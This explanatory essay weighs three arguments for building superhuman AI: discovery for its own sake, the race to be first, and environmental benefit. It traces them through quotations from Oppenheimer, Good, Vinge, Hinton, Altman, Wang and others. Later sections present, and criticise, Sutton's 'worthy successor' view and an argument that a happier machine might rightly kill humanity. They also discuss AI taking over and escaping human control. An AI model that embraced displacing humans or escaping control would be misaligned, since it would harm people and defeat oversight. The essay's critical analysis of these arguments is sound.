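# Three justifications for building superhuman AI: discovery for its own sake, the race to be first, and solving environmental problems

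## What the three justifications claim

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Nobody has built it yet, but some of the world's largest companies are trying to, and governments have begun to treat it as a prize. People who are trying to build it, or who defend the effort, have given three reasons for going ahead. The first is that creating an intelligence greater than our own would be a great discovery, worth making for its own sake. The second is that someone will build it regardless, so the right people should build it first. The third is that it could model environmental threats such as climate change and help to solve them.

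Each justification can be stated in one sentence but depends on several claims, some about values and many about facts. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, so it helps to separate them before weighing the justifications.

### The terms

The definition above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a "superintelligence" as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from doing original science to judging wisely and dealing with people. A draft book chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, quotes this as the canonical description. Bostrom defines superintelligence only by its performance, so it could be one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it could be conscious or not. According to the chapter, people now usually also assume that it will run on something like today's large language models,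 the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge quantities of text.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, a stage short of superhuman AI. Companies do not always use the term that way. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Keep the Future Human, an essay critical of the race to build AGI, takes this definition as a sign of what investors are paying for. A system could meet OpenAI's standard by doing most paid jobs better than most workers and still fall well short of the best physicists.

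Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess, predicting protein structures or forecasting the weather. It can be far better than any person at that task. A chess program that beats every champion is still not superhuman AI, because it can only play chess.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Alignment, which many of these companies name as a central problem, means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, someone gives a very capable system the single goal of making paperclips, and it turns all available matter into paperclips, including people, because nobody added the goal of leaving people unharmed. Even careful developers would have to decide whose values to use and what to do when they conflict.

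*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* disputes that "smarter than humans in every field" has one clear meaning. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities, each suited to its own life, and are hard to rank on a single scale. If intelligence has many dimensions, "superhuman" might mean the highest possible ability on all of them, or it might mean a system much like a person but better at the particular skills a problem demands. This difference matters a good deal to the environmental argument but hardly affects the discovery argument.

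### Where "because it's there" comes from

George Mallory, an English mountaineer, joined the first two British expeditions to Everest, in 1921 and 1922, and lectured in the United States in early 1923 to raise money for another. On 18 March 1923 the New York Times printed a story headlined "Climbing Mount Everest is work for supermen". *Because it's there*, published by This Day in Quotes, transcribes the story's opening, in which Mallory gives "Because it's there" as his reason for going back. He explained that nobody had yet climbed the world's highest peak and that "its existence is a challenge". He called the wish to climb it instinctive, "a part, I suppose, of man's desire to conquer the universe".

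Mallory may never have said the famous part. Colin Wells, writing for the British Mountaineering Council, thinks a reporter or copy editor probably made up the phrase as shorthand, and calls the evidence circumstantial but strong. *The Vulgarity of Success*, in the London Review of Books, says instead that a tired Mallory gave the answer on the spur of the moment after a lecture, as he later said, though the reporter may have misheard him. (The essay's details need some caution, since it says Mallory went to Oxford and Wells says Cambridge.) The longer answer does not settle the matter, because it comes from the same newspaper.

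People also disagree about what the words meant. According to a 1988 Los Angeles Times column, *Admitting an Error Because It Is There*, some of Mallory's friends thought he was merely irritated by a question he had heard a thousand times. The column also quotes the Everest historian Walt Unsworth, who thought Mallory used "there" for a mystical feeling he could not otherwise express.

Everest existed whether or not anyone climbed it, but a superhuman AI is only a possibility until someone builds it, so the phrase changes meaning when applied to AI. The phrase also leaves out the deaths on Everest. An avalanche on the 1922 expedition killed seven porters, and Mallory blamed himself in a letter to his wife. He chose the risk that killed him on the mountain in 1924, but the porters had died for an ambition that was far more his than theirs.

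### Motive, excuse and justification

Mallory's answer explains why a man climbs but leaves open whether he should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes motivating reasons, which the agent believes favour the act, from normative reasons, which really do favour it. Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but some ministers may have voted for it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Their shares explain their votes but neither justify the tax nor make it a bad one. A motive can even fully explain an act that has no justification, as when Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful.

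The same caution applies to AI companies. According to Keep the Future Human, companies invest in AGI in particular because it could replace workers one for one, and wages are a large part of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion a year. If this is their motive, it is a good reason to check their public justifications closely, but it doesn't show that those justifications are false.

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished excuses from justifications in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. In Austin's example, a person who dropped a tea-tray could justify it by saying "an emotional storm was about to break out" or excuse it by saying "there was a wasp."

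The line between justification and excuse is less sharp than the example suggests. Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that both defences clear a person of blame, and that philosophers have found it hard to agree on how they differ. *Excuse, justification and collapse* discusses the worry that many excuses, perhaps all, turn into justifications when examined closely. Austin wavered over a case that bears directly on AI. He wrote that someone who pleads that he had no choice has "an excuse (or justification)", and may still accept responsibility.

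"Someone will build it anyway" can be an excuse or a justification. It is an excuse if a lab director means "blame us less, since others would have done the same," and a justification if the director means "the world is better off because we got there before them." The justification requires evidence that the world is in fact better off. Only a justification can show that building superhuman AI is right, so the premises below state all three arguments as justifications.

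### The discovery argument

1. Creating superhuman intelligence would be a great discovery.
2. Such a discovery has value in itself, apart from anything people do with it.
3. That value outweighs the risk of making it.

Therefore superhuman AI is worth building.

The first premise conflates understanding intelligence with creating it in a new material, two aims that Keep the Future Human attributes to the field's academic years. A lab's staff might train a superhuman system without being able to explain how it works. That would certainly be an achievement, but it is less clear that they would have learned what intelligence is.

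If discovery is valuable "in itself", its value cannot depend on its uses, so a defender who cites new medicines or clean energy is making a different argument. Read strictly, the first two premises supply what philosophers call a pro tanto reason, one that counts in favour of an act but that other reasons can outweigh. For example, a joke's being funny is a reason to tell it, but someone's embarrassment may be a stronger reason to keep quiet.

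The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, which compares a value nobody knows how to measure with a risk to people who had no part in the decision. The comparison also depends on the alternative to building now. Never building would forfeit the whole value of the discovery, whereas building in thirty years, with a better grasp of alignment, would forfeit only the value of having it sooner, which could be much smaller.

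### The race argument

1. Someone will build superhuman AI whatever we do. (This is the inevitability premise.)
2. Whoever builds it first will shape the outcome for everyone.
3. We would do better with that position than the others would.
4. Our taking part does not raise the danger enough to cancel the gain.

Therefore it is better that we build it first.

"We" can mean a company or a country, and the evidence for the premises depends on which one is meant. Several domestic rivals may remain if one company drops out, but none will if the whole country does.

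The premise that superhuman AI is inevitable also has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that nothing we do affects whether or when it arrives. The weak reading is that somebody will build it eventually, but our choices can move the date by years. The weak reading is easier to believe, but it is a weaker reason to race, because a later date might leave time for alignment research or for an agreement among the racers.

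The second premise rests on the fear that the first to succeed would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Keep the Future Human reports this fear among military and intelligence leaders and argues that it rests on an unstated assumption that the builder can control what it has built. If the builder can't, it matters much less who comes first. The essay argues that no human institution could reliably control superhuman AI. Those who think the risk is worth taking usually add the condition that people do the work of aligning the system, and a defender of the race can add that a careful builder is more likely to do that work than a careless one.

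In the third premise, every racer claims that it would hold such power better than the others would, and at most one of them can be right.

For the fourth, a little arithmetic shows what the argument needs. Let *p* be the amount by which our joining raises the chance that we are first, and *G* the amount by which the world does better if we are first than if a rival is. Let *q* be the amount by which our joining raises the chance of a disaster, for instance because everyone hurries, and *L* the loss if the disaster happens. Joining pays only if

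*p* × *G* > *q* × *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining the race raises our chance of being first by 30 percentage points and the chance of disaster by one point. Joining is then worthwhile if the disaster would be less than 30 times as bad as our winning would be good. That condition is hard to meet for someone who thinks the disaster could be human extinction, but it may be very easy to meet for someone who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction.

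### The environmental argument

1. Progress against environmental threats is slow because of the limits on what people can model or invent.
2. Superhuman AI would remove those limits.
3. Narrow AI would not do as well.
4. Superhuman AI would come in time.
5. Its own costs would be smaller than the harm it prevented.

Therefore superhuman AI is worth building.

The first premise is one explanation of why problems like climate change persist. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* gives another, attributing their persistence partly to the difficulty of coordination, since many parties who habitually act in their own short-term interest must change their behavior together. On that view, a solution must work, be morally acceptable to everyone and fit within limited time and money, and better models would supply only part of it. Both explanations can be partly true. A cheap enough invention makes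 coordination easier, because people need less persuading to adopt something that saves them money.

The second premise depends on which kind of superhuman AI is meant. According to the chapter, nobody knows how to build a system with the highest possible ability in everything, and such a system might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late. A more modest system would be easier to build but might lack the ability the problem requires. The chapter accepts that a modest system could still find a cheap and practical answer to climate change, but argues that there is no good reason to count on this. Its latest references date from 2024, so its remarks on the limits of current AI describe an earlier generation of systems.

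People who list the benefits of superhuman AI can easily overlook the third premise. Keep the Future Human asks whether goals such as new medicines and new materials require AGI rather than just AI, and the same question applies to climate models. Only the part of the benefit that narrow AI could not deliver counts in favour of superhuman AI.

The last two premises concern timing and harm. Data centres use large amounts of electricity and water, but some people have proposed speeding up AI development anyway, in the hope that the resulting system will make up for the damage. That plan accepts nearly certain emissions now for an uncertain benefit later. A defender can reply that the benefits to future generations would be large enough to outweigh almost any harm today. The chapter answers that even a very large benefit does not justify the harm if there is little reason to expect it. The possible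 harms also include the danger from a misaligned system.

All five premises have to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

### What could test each premise

| Argument | Premise | Evidence able to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Creating superhuman intelligence is a great discovery | Philosophical argument about what counts as discovery; how well builders understand their own systems |
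| Discovery | It has value in itself | Philosophical argument; no measurement can decide it |
| Discovery | The value outweighs the risk | Expert estimates of the risk; surveys of how much risk the public accepts; ethical argument about imposing it |
| Race | Someone will build it whatever we do | Histories of technologies that people held back; what rivals did when one developer slowed down |
| Race | Who is first shapes the outcome | Histories of earlier technology races; how long leads in AI last |
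| Race | We would do better than the others | The conduct of companies and governments, including promises kept and broken |
| Race | Taking part does not cancel the gain | Formal models and simulated races; rivals' reactions to a new entrant |
| Environment | What we can model or invent limits progress | Studies of what delays environmental action |
| Environment | Superhuman AI would remove the limit | Only indirect evidence, from what present AI adds to research |
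| Environment | Narrow AI would not do as well | Trials of narrow AI in weather and climate modelling |
| Environment | It would come in time | Expert forecasts of AI progress, set against environmental deadlines |
| Environment | Its costs would be smaller | Estimates of AI's emissions and water use, and of the emissions it could save; expert estimates of the danger from misaligned systems |

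## What the people building superhuman AI have given as their reasons

People's stated reasons are often weak evidence of their motives. Founders choose reasons that will win over investors and recruits or calm legislators. A remark that makes the speaker look bad is unlikely to be public relations, and a private email usually reveals more than a company's blog post. Explanations given years later need extra caution, because by then the speaker knows how things turned out and has a reputation to protect.

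### Oppenheimer's "technically sweet"

AI researchers took their best-known phrase for the pull of discovery, "technically sweet," from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. He used it on 13 April 1954, at a US Atomic Energy Commission hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He added that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success (transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

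Oppenheimer was explaining a change in his view of the hydrogen bomb, though people often take him to have meant the atomic bomb. He did say that it had gone that way with the atomic bomb too, which he thought nobody had opposed making. In late 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee he chaired had advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Nobody then had a workable design. In Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a witness recalls that there was still "no clear technical program" when President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, and that the existing plan looked less promising as time went on. By early 1951 physicists had found a far better design. Oppenheimer told the hearing he could hardly imagine his committee taking the same tone in 1949 if it had known what it learned later.

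So the remark is less of a confession than it sounds, because his opponents were treating his resistance to the hydrogen bomb as a sign of disloyalty, and it may have been safer to say that the design had improved than to defend his earlier objections. He also made a race argument at the hearing. He said that if he knew the Russians had six hydrogen bombs, he would urge the United States to have some too, although he also thought an American rush would speed up the Soviet one. Curiosity and rivalry both influenced him, and his testimony doesn't show how much each counted.

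### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, gave an early reason for building superhuman AI. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." "Ultraintelligent machine" was his term for roughly what people now call superhuman AI. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers often leave out this condition, and the quotation in the New Statesman (2023) stops just before it.

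Barrat suggests, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that Good believed survival depended on the machine because problems such as the nuclear arms race and pollution had outgrown human thinking, and because he had already seen machines help to win a war. The link to the war is Barrat's inference. Good himself wrote that the machines would create social problems but might solve them, along with the problems "created by microbes and men". The new problems he had listed in 1962 included overpopulation, once the machines had eliminated disease, and unemployment, once they had designed efficient robots. His reasoning is closest to the environmental argument, because he wanted the machine to deal with dangers that people could not think their way out of. He wanted it early, and most people who now make the environmental argument do too.

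Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was an influential early advocate of the inevitability premise. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought nobody could prevent it, even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that advances in automation give their owners such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

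Vinge offered this as a gloomy prediction rather than a reason to build anything. He thought human extinction was possible, and he expected competition to undermine safety, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would leave it less able than its unrestricted rivals. His claim was also narrower than the slogan it resembles. He allowed that superhuman AI might be impossible, for instance if single neurons do far more computing than most people assume. He also thought people could still choose the conditions under which it began, and he recommended more work on tools that make humans cleverer. He based his claim that prohibition fails on a general point about competition, and the only prohibitions he mentioned came from fiction, so real cases in which governments restricted a technology are a fair test of that claim.

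Five years later Good took the same view of competition and gave up his own earlier conclusion. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers gave him an award in 1998 and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Barrat later got a copy from Good's assistant. In it Good recalls his sentence about survival, attributes it to the Cold War, and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thinks international competition will make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings."

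The biography is playful and gives no argument, so it is poor evidence about the danger. It does show that someone can believe superhuman AI is inevitable without being reassured by that. In 1998 Good believed, like those racing to build it today, that rivalry would drive everyone on, but he didn't think it mattered who got there first.

### Two private remarks from 2015

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was working at Google and gave the keynote speech at a Royal Society conference. A New Yorker reporter overheard him afterwards talking to Nick Bostrom. The blog post *Horikoshi among us today* (2015) reprints the exchange. Hinton said that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could offer "the usual arguments",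 but admitted his real reason was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

Hinton's answer is unusually good evidence of a motive because it did him no credit and he set it against "the usual arguments", presumably the benefits researchers list when asked. But he also thought the danger was more than fifty years away, which made it easier to indulge his curiosity. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), many prominent researchers at the time found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. Like Mallory's answer, Hinton's left a gap, because it explained why he did the research but didn't claim that the discovery would be worth the terror he predicted.

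Sam Altman, who was then planning the laboratory that became OpenAI, gave a different reason in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk. He thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Altman had set out most of the race argument in a couple of sentences. He probably meant it, since he was writing in private, before OpenAI had a product or a public image. But he was also seeking money from a man who already feared what Google might do with AI, and the argument was well suited to him. Altman also left out the obvious problem that founding another laboratory adds a competitor to the race. OpenAI's early promises partly addressed this. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, recalled in the Taipei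 Times in 2025 that Altman had said his team would stop and collaborate if another laboratory came closer to AGI. She thought this now looked like "a pipe dream".

### 2023: a company policy and an excuse

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI's upside as so great that stopping its development forever was not "possible or desirable". A few months later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever gave "two fundamental reasons" for building the technology. The first was that it would lead to a much better world, with astonishing economic growth and help with problems that people could not solve alone. The second was that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". Because the rewards were huge, the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of builders was growing rapidly,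 they thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, partly because the three founders also proposed ways to control the pace of AI development. They suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. They also wanted an international agency with powers to inspect and restrict the most capable systems, and thought that tracking computing power and energy use could do much to make this practical. If so, people can slow the technology down, and only the weak reading of the inevitability premise holds. OpenAI was also making AI cheaper and drawing rivals into the market, so it can't treat falling costs and growing competition as independent of its own actions.

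Hinton left Google that same spring. He told the New York Times that a part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." "Excuse" is the right word in Austin's terms, whereas Altman's 2015 email had offered a justification.

The newspaper also reported that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, but no longer did. He had changed his mind about the timing, having previously thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. This suggests that he could accept "too sweet" as a reason as long as he thought the danger would fall to another generation. Regret may have affected how he remembered his motives, though, and one man's change of heart is weak evidence about the researchers who stayed. Hinton said that he left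 so that he could discuss the dangers without considering how this affected Google. Other employees of AI companies may also hold back when they talk about their work.

### China and the climate, 2024 and 2025

Altman had wanted someone to beat Google. By 2024, people most often named China as the rival. In June of that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superhuman AI soon afterwards. He expected the country that had superhuman AI to gain a decisive military advantage, so he argued that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of China. He also argued that a comfortable lead would give the leader time to make its systems safe, which appeals to people who worry about safety. Aschenbrenner had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood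 to profit if people believed that AGI was near. His argument could still be right, but a lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to make its systems safe.

The White House adopted the language of the race in July 2025, in a plan called *Winning the Race*. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan argues for American dominance in AI generally, including chips, data centres and exports, and a government could carry out nearly all of it without trying to build superhuman AI. People who cite it in support of the race argument still need to justify the dangerous step from leading in AI to building an AI that outperforms everyone at everything.

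The environmental argument appears more often in lists of benefits than as anyone's main reason. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind (now Google's main AI laboratory) in 2010, believed AGI would cure cancer and solve climate change, according to Olson's column in the Taipei Times. Altman's September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* lists "fixing the climate", a space colony and the discovery of all of physics as triumphs that would one day become commonplace, but it doesn't explain how AI would fix the climate.

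Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a more definite case in October 2024, when an audience in Washington asked about the energy that data centres use. He said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, because people were not organised to meet them, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. This resembles the argument that "someone will build it anyway", because in both cases the harm is said to be coming regardless, so our contribution to it hardly counts. But if the obstacle is a lack of organisation, as he said, more intelligence would help only by producing an invention cheap enough to need less organising, and he did not say how likely that was.

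Olson doubts that the companies kept to their noble aims under commercial pressure. She points out that DeepMind's website had dropped material on health research and new forms of energy and now prominently featured Gemini, Google's flagship AI. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, which Altman had founded as a non-profit "free from financial obligations". The website is weak evidence, since it shows what a company wants to advertise rather than what its scientists work on. Her other point bears more directly on the environmental argument, because it concerns work that could start without AGI. She writes that a company aiming to help the climate could set itself a measurable target, such as improving energy grids enough to cut carbon emissions by 20 percent.

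### How the reasons had shifted by late 2026

Altman had changed his emphasis by April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still promised widespread flourishing, but warned that the good outcome "is not guaranteed". He worried about who would hold power. TechRadar quotes him as saying that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or power would be decentralised among people. TechRadar also found his language much softer than in an earlier document, where he had announced that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence.

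In November a mathematician at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI. Two days later Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, published a long post that began "Superintelligence is arriving." TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him criticising the industry's "lazy" habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve. In a follow-up that appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and that leaders mattered more than ever.

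This is striking from someone whose job is to build superhuman AI, but Wang questioned less than the headlines suggest. He seems to have thought that superhuman AI was coming and that people could choose what kind of future it brought, which is close to what Vinge wrote in 1993. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* adds that Wang called for the whole industry to leave its "default path" but did not say whether Meta was on it. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. In his defence, Wang wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model by months over safety. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted every laboratory to devote most of its computing power to customers rather than to recursive self-improvement.

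Wang's post also shows that the old excitement about discovery persisted. He called the proof the greatest intellectual achievement in human history. Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, said many physicists would rank the discovery of the atomic bomb as "a homework problem" beside it. But he was thrilled by a discovery that someone made with an AI, which is a benefit of the AI and doesn't support the discovery argument.

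OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Altman and Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and gave as their reasons scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for disease and national security, but not climate change. They also proposed limiting how much smarter than people superintelligence should become, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They wanted developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They said the company would give up on superintelligence rather than create it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future".

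OpenAI had doubted in 2023 that anyone could stop superintelligence, but it was now asking every frontier lab to be willing never to build it. If all the labs could keep that commitment, the strong reading of the inevitability premise is false. If they could not, the commitment means only that OpenAI would hold back while someone else built superintelligence. The change is less abrupt than it seems, since OpenAI had already suggested limiting the speed of progress in 2023 and was now adding a limit on how far it should go.

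It is unclear how much the essay reveals about Altman's motives. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full, he conceded that the idea was "not a natural position" for him. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about it. The joke is a little unfair, because OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But shared standards would also benefit the company, which would no longer have to make such sacrifices alone. The essay proposes measuring capability by how well a model predicts text, yet it sets no threshold and names nobody to judge when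 control is at risk, and a promise to stop means little until someone specifies what would trigger it.

### Aguirre's account: from curiosity to profit and power

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote Keep the Future Human, thinks the motives changed as money came into the field. He says that until about 2020, AI was mostly an academic subject driven by curiosity. Researchers paid little attention to benefits or dangers, and when asked why AI was worth developing, they gave vague answers about new medicines and new materials. Then some of the world's largest companies turned the research into an engineering business, and the researchers were "no longer in charge of the process". Companies openly say they want productivity and profit. Governments speak of economic and scientific leadership, while Aguirre believes their military planners privately ask how to get AGI first. He sees a wish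 for power beneath these motives, with each competitor presenting itself as a responsible steward.

Parts of Aguirre's account fit the record well. Hinton in 2015 matches his curious academic almost exactly, and even mentioned the "usual arguments" without giving them. OpenAI's path from non-profit to a company with billions of dollars from Microsoft fits too. The dates fit less well. Good wrote about human survival in the middle of the Cold War, Vinge wrote about military advantage in 1993, and Altman wanted to beat Google five years before Aguirre's turning point. Rivalry was a motive early on, and Wang's delight in the Riemann proof suggests that curiosity remains one, so it would be more accurate to say that the people motivated by curiosity lost control of the budget.

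Aguirre's claims about hidden motives are harder to check. He says there is "no doubt" about what certain military leaders discuss in private, but he offers no record of such a meeting. He is also campaigning against AGI, which gives him reason to prefer an unflattering account. Most people in the field probably have several motives, including salary, interest in the problem, prestige and a sincere hope of doing good, and they may not know which one matters most.

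What companies do when slowing down costs them money is better evidence of their motives than an essay like OpenAI's, which a company might publish whatever its motives. A company that is racing only because it expects others to build superhuman AI anyway should welcome a binding agreement to stop, as long as it can check that its rivals are stopping too. A company that is racing for profit or power should prefer an agreement that preserves its lead, or no agreement at all.

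## Ethical arguments about discovery for its own sake and "someone else will do it"

Hinton found the prospect of discovery "too sweet", and Oppenheimer thought scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". Both men were describing a temptation. Others have made a much stronger case, arguing that curiosity is a good reason to do research even when the research has no visible use.

### The case for curiosity

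Abraham Flexner was the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which gave Albert Einstein and other scholars time to think and no duties. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Flexner (1939) recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman chose Marconi, the inventor of radio. Flexner replied that Marconi's share in radio was "practically negligible", because James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865 and Heinrich Hertz had detected them in the late 1880s. Neither man had cared about their practical use.

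Flexner also told the story of Paul Ehrlich, who as a student of seventeen neglected his dissections and covered his desk with spots of dye. When his professor asked what he was doing, he said he was just trying things out. This led to staining methods that helped doctors tell bacteria apart and that thousands of hospitals used to examine blood. Nobody could have planned this result, and a funder who insisted on usefulness would have harmed medicine by sending Ehrlich back to his dissections.

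But Flexner thought a symphony, a mathematical truth or a new scientific fact needs no justification beyond itself, so his case did not depend on such results. This is the strongest form of the discovery argument. Knowledge is one of the things that make life worth living, and people who pursued only what was useful would miss much of what makes useful things worth having.

Scientists also have a political reason to resist outside control. Flexner wrote when Germany and Italy had made their universities serve a creed. In the 1970s critics wanted molecular biologists to avoid subjects such as genetics and ageing. *Limiting science* (1978), a biologist's reply, argued that basic research works only if scientists choose its direction, but accepted that society must decide its pace. So someone can firmly defend free inquiry and still support pacing, which limits how fast developers advance but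 not which questions they ask.

*An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, an essay from the California Institute of Technology, argues for leaving nearly all research unrestrained, because its author doubted that anyone can tell in advance which knowledge we would be better off without. He allowed that the set of exceptions "may not be null". He also thought scientists should consider the order in which they make discoveries. For AI, it would be better to learn how to control a superhuman system before learning how to build one.

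Flexner's argument fits the frontier labs badly. They spend enormous sums on a product they have described in advance, which makes them more like Marconi, whom Flexner called a clever inventor "with no thought but use". Some of their researchers may well be as curious as Ehrlich, but Flexner's case for institutions that leave such people alone does not justify paying for the largest project they can imagine.

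Discoveries with unforeseen uses can also cause unforeseen harms. Flexner thought scientists were no more to blame for dynamite and poison gas than for an earthquake, because they had not meant their work for war. That is fair to a chemist who had no idea what his compounds would do, but developers who warn the public about their own product can't claim the same ignorance. Flexner's institute also had a part in the atomic bomb. Robbert Dijkgraaf, a later director, points out that Einstein, one of Flexner's first appointments, wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 urging him to start a project to build it.

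### Superhuman AI as a successor

Flexner valued the knowledge that people would gain. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also values the new minds themselves. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking that digital minds or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us: no government or organisation can give humanity a single point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

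Sutton thinks we should be proud of this. Animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He ranks the change with the formation of stars, planets and life. He thinks it is up to us whether we see such minds as our offspring or as monsters. In the abstract of a recent talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". People often call the idea a "worthy successor", which is also the title of Daniel Faggella's podcast series, on which Sutton appeared (*Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*).

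*When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right* (Torres, 2014) gives a moral argument for creating a superhuman mind. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought human extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all the valuable lives that might have followed. A superhuman mind might be capable of far more happiness than we are, just as we are capable of more than a guinea pig. If preventing future human lives is a terrible loss, failing to create this mind could be a greater one.

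Torres then follows the argument to a conclusion few people will want to accept. If we ought to maximise total happiness, and the machine can enjoy more of it than all of humanity together, then we should let it kill us whenever that makes it happy enough. The argument also requires the machine to be conscious, since a system that felt nothing would have no happiness to weigh against ours. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious.

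Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps and still objected. The Nazis were human too, he said, so kinship with our successors is not much comfort. And someone living under the tsar who wanted change would still have been wise to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks would bring before supporting them. Sutton answered that most people have never had any say over who controls nuclear weapons, that humanity's record is pretty bad, and that we should avoid a feeling of "entitlement" to the future. He has a point, since parents do have to accept that their grandchildren will hold values they find strange. But it seems odd to call people entitled for objecting to successors who would take power by getting rid of them, which grandchildren don't usually do to their grandparents.

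Sutton's own views raise two further difficulties. He says that we understand the minds we design, whereas we can have children without understanding how intelligence works. But today's developers often can't explain how their systems work, so the systems are like children in this respect. He also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". If he means this, nobody should build humanity's successor without asking humanity first, and he disagrees much less with people who urge caution.

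### Risk to people who never agreed

A climber mainly risks his own life. The porters who died on Mallory's 1922 expedition had at least taken the job, though they did it for wages and not to reach the summit. A developer of superhuman AI may endanger billions of people who haven't agreed to the risk, many of whom have never heard of the project.

It would be too strict to demand everyone's consent. We let drivers endanger pedestrians and airliners fly over houses without asking the people put at risk. We tolerate this because the risk to each person is small, most people share in the benefits, and the law can make a careless driver pay compensation. After a disaster that killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive it. The benefits are also less evenly spread if discovery is the only one we count, because the satisfaction of having made a new kind of mind would go mostly to its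 makers. A defender can reply that the knowledge would belong to everybody, as Maxwell's does. Many people might value it, but they would probably want a say in how much danger to accept for it.

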